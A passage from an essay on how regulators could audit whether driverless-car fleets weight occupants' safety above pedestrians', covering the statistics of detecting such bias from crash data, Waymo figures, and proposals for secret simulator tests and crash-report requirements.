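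An auditor could also compare a fleet's occupied cars with its empty ones. If the fleet favours its occupants, its cars should endanger pedestrians more when they carry a passenger. This comparison would need no human benchmark, although trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed. Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes are far too few to divide this way. The comparison would also miss any favouritism, however strong, if a company programmed every car to drive as if someone were aboard.

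### Why fewer pedestrian injuries do not reveal the weight

A driverless car doesn't get drunk or look at a phone, and it can watch in every direction at once, so it will avoid most collisions with pedestrians and cyclists whatever its occupant weight. Suppose human drivers in the lorry example killed 20 cyclists per billion passes. Cars with an occupant weight of 20 would kill 2, a reduction of 90%, and impartial cars would kill 0.4, a reduction of 98%. The company that made the cars with a weight of 20 could truthfully advertise the 90% reduction, even though its cars would kill five times as many cyclists as impartial cars.

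A better statistic would be the share of deaths that occur outside the car. Suppose this share is 50% for an impartial fleet, and that favouring occupants moves one death in ten from inside to outside, which raises it to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the number of deaths needed is

N = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

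Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 22 times per billion miles. If each involvement meant one death, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to travel 8.8 billion miles to produce 194 deaths, 32 times as far as Waymo has driven. A fleet five times safer would need 44 billion miles. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace even 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years.

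This also assumes that somebody knows the share for an impartial fleet. Comparing two companies' fleets would avoid that assumption, but it would need data on about 390 deaths in each.

Counting serious injuries doesn't solve the problem, because Waymo has had only about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death. Counting injuries of any severity is more promising. In September, Waymo said its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, which implies that its cars were in about 183. That is close to the 194 needed, although crashes of empty cars would not count. Minor injuries are an imperfect guide to deaths, but the main obstacle is that the public data do not show who was hurt.

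### What a combined audit would need

Before approval, the company would declare its occupant weight, or the range it expects from a learned planner, and hand over its injury model. An auditor would then run secret paired tests on the exact software version the cars will use, and repeat some of them on a track. Every significant update would need another round, since retraining could unintentionally change a planner's priorities.

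The regulator would also have to allow for measurement error. If a simulator test can be wrong by 39%, only a measured weight above about 1.6 would clearly break a limit of 1. A company could exploit that margin, so the auditor should test many different scenes. Random errors would then tend to cancel out, making a consistent lean towards occupants easier to detect.

After a serious crash, investigators would need direct access to the log, including the paths the car rejected, and a copy of the software so they could replay the scene. The company could still give its own account, but nobody would have to rely on it.

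Fleet statistics would mainly help auditors decide what to investigate. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every company to report its mileage by month and location. Reports should also separate miles with and without passengers, and record how many people each crash injured inside the automated car and outside it. If the share of injuries outside the car rose after a software update, auditors would know which version to test, although the figures would not show how much weight the software gives to occupants.

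EU authorities already have many of the necessary powers, including the power to inspect confidential material and test any performance requirement, so the most urgent task there is to write a test for the non-subordination rule. The United States has no approval stage at which to run such a test, but its regulator could start by adding the two injury counts to the crash reports that companies already file.
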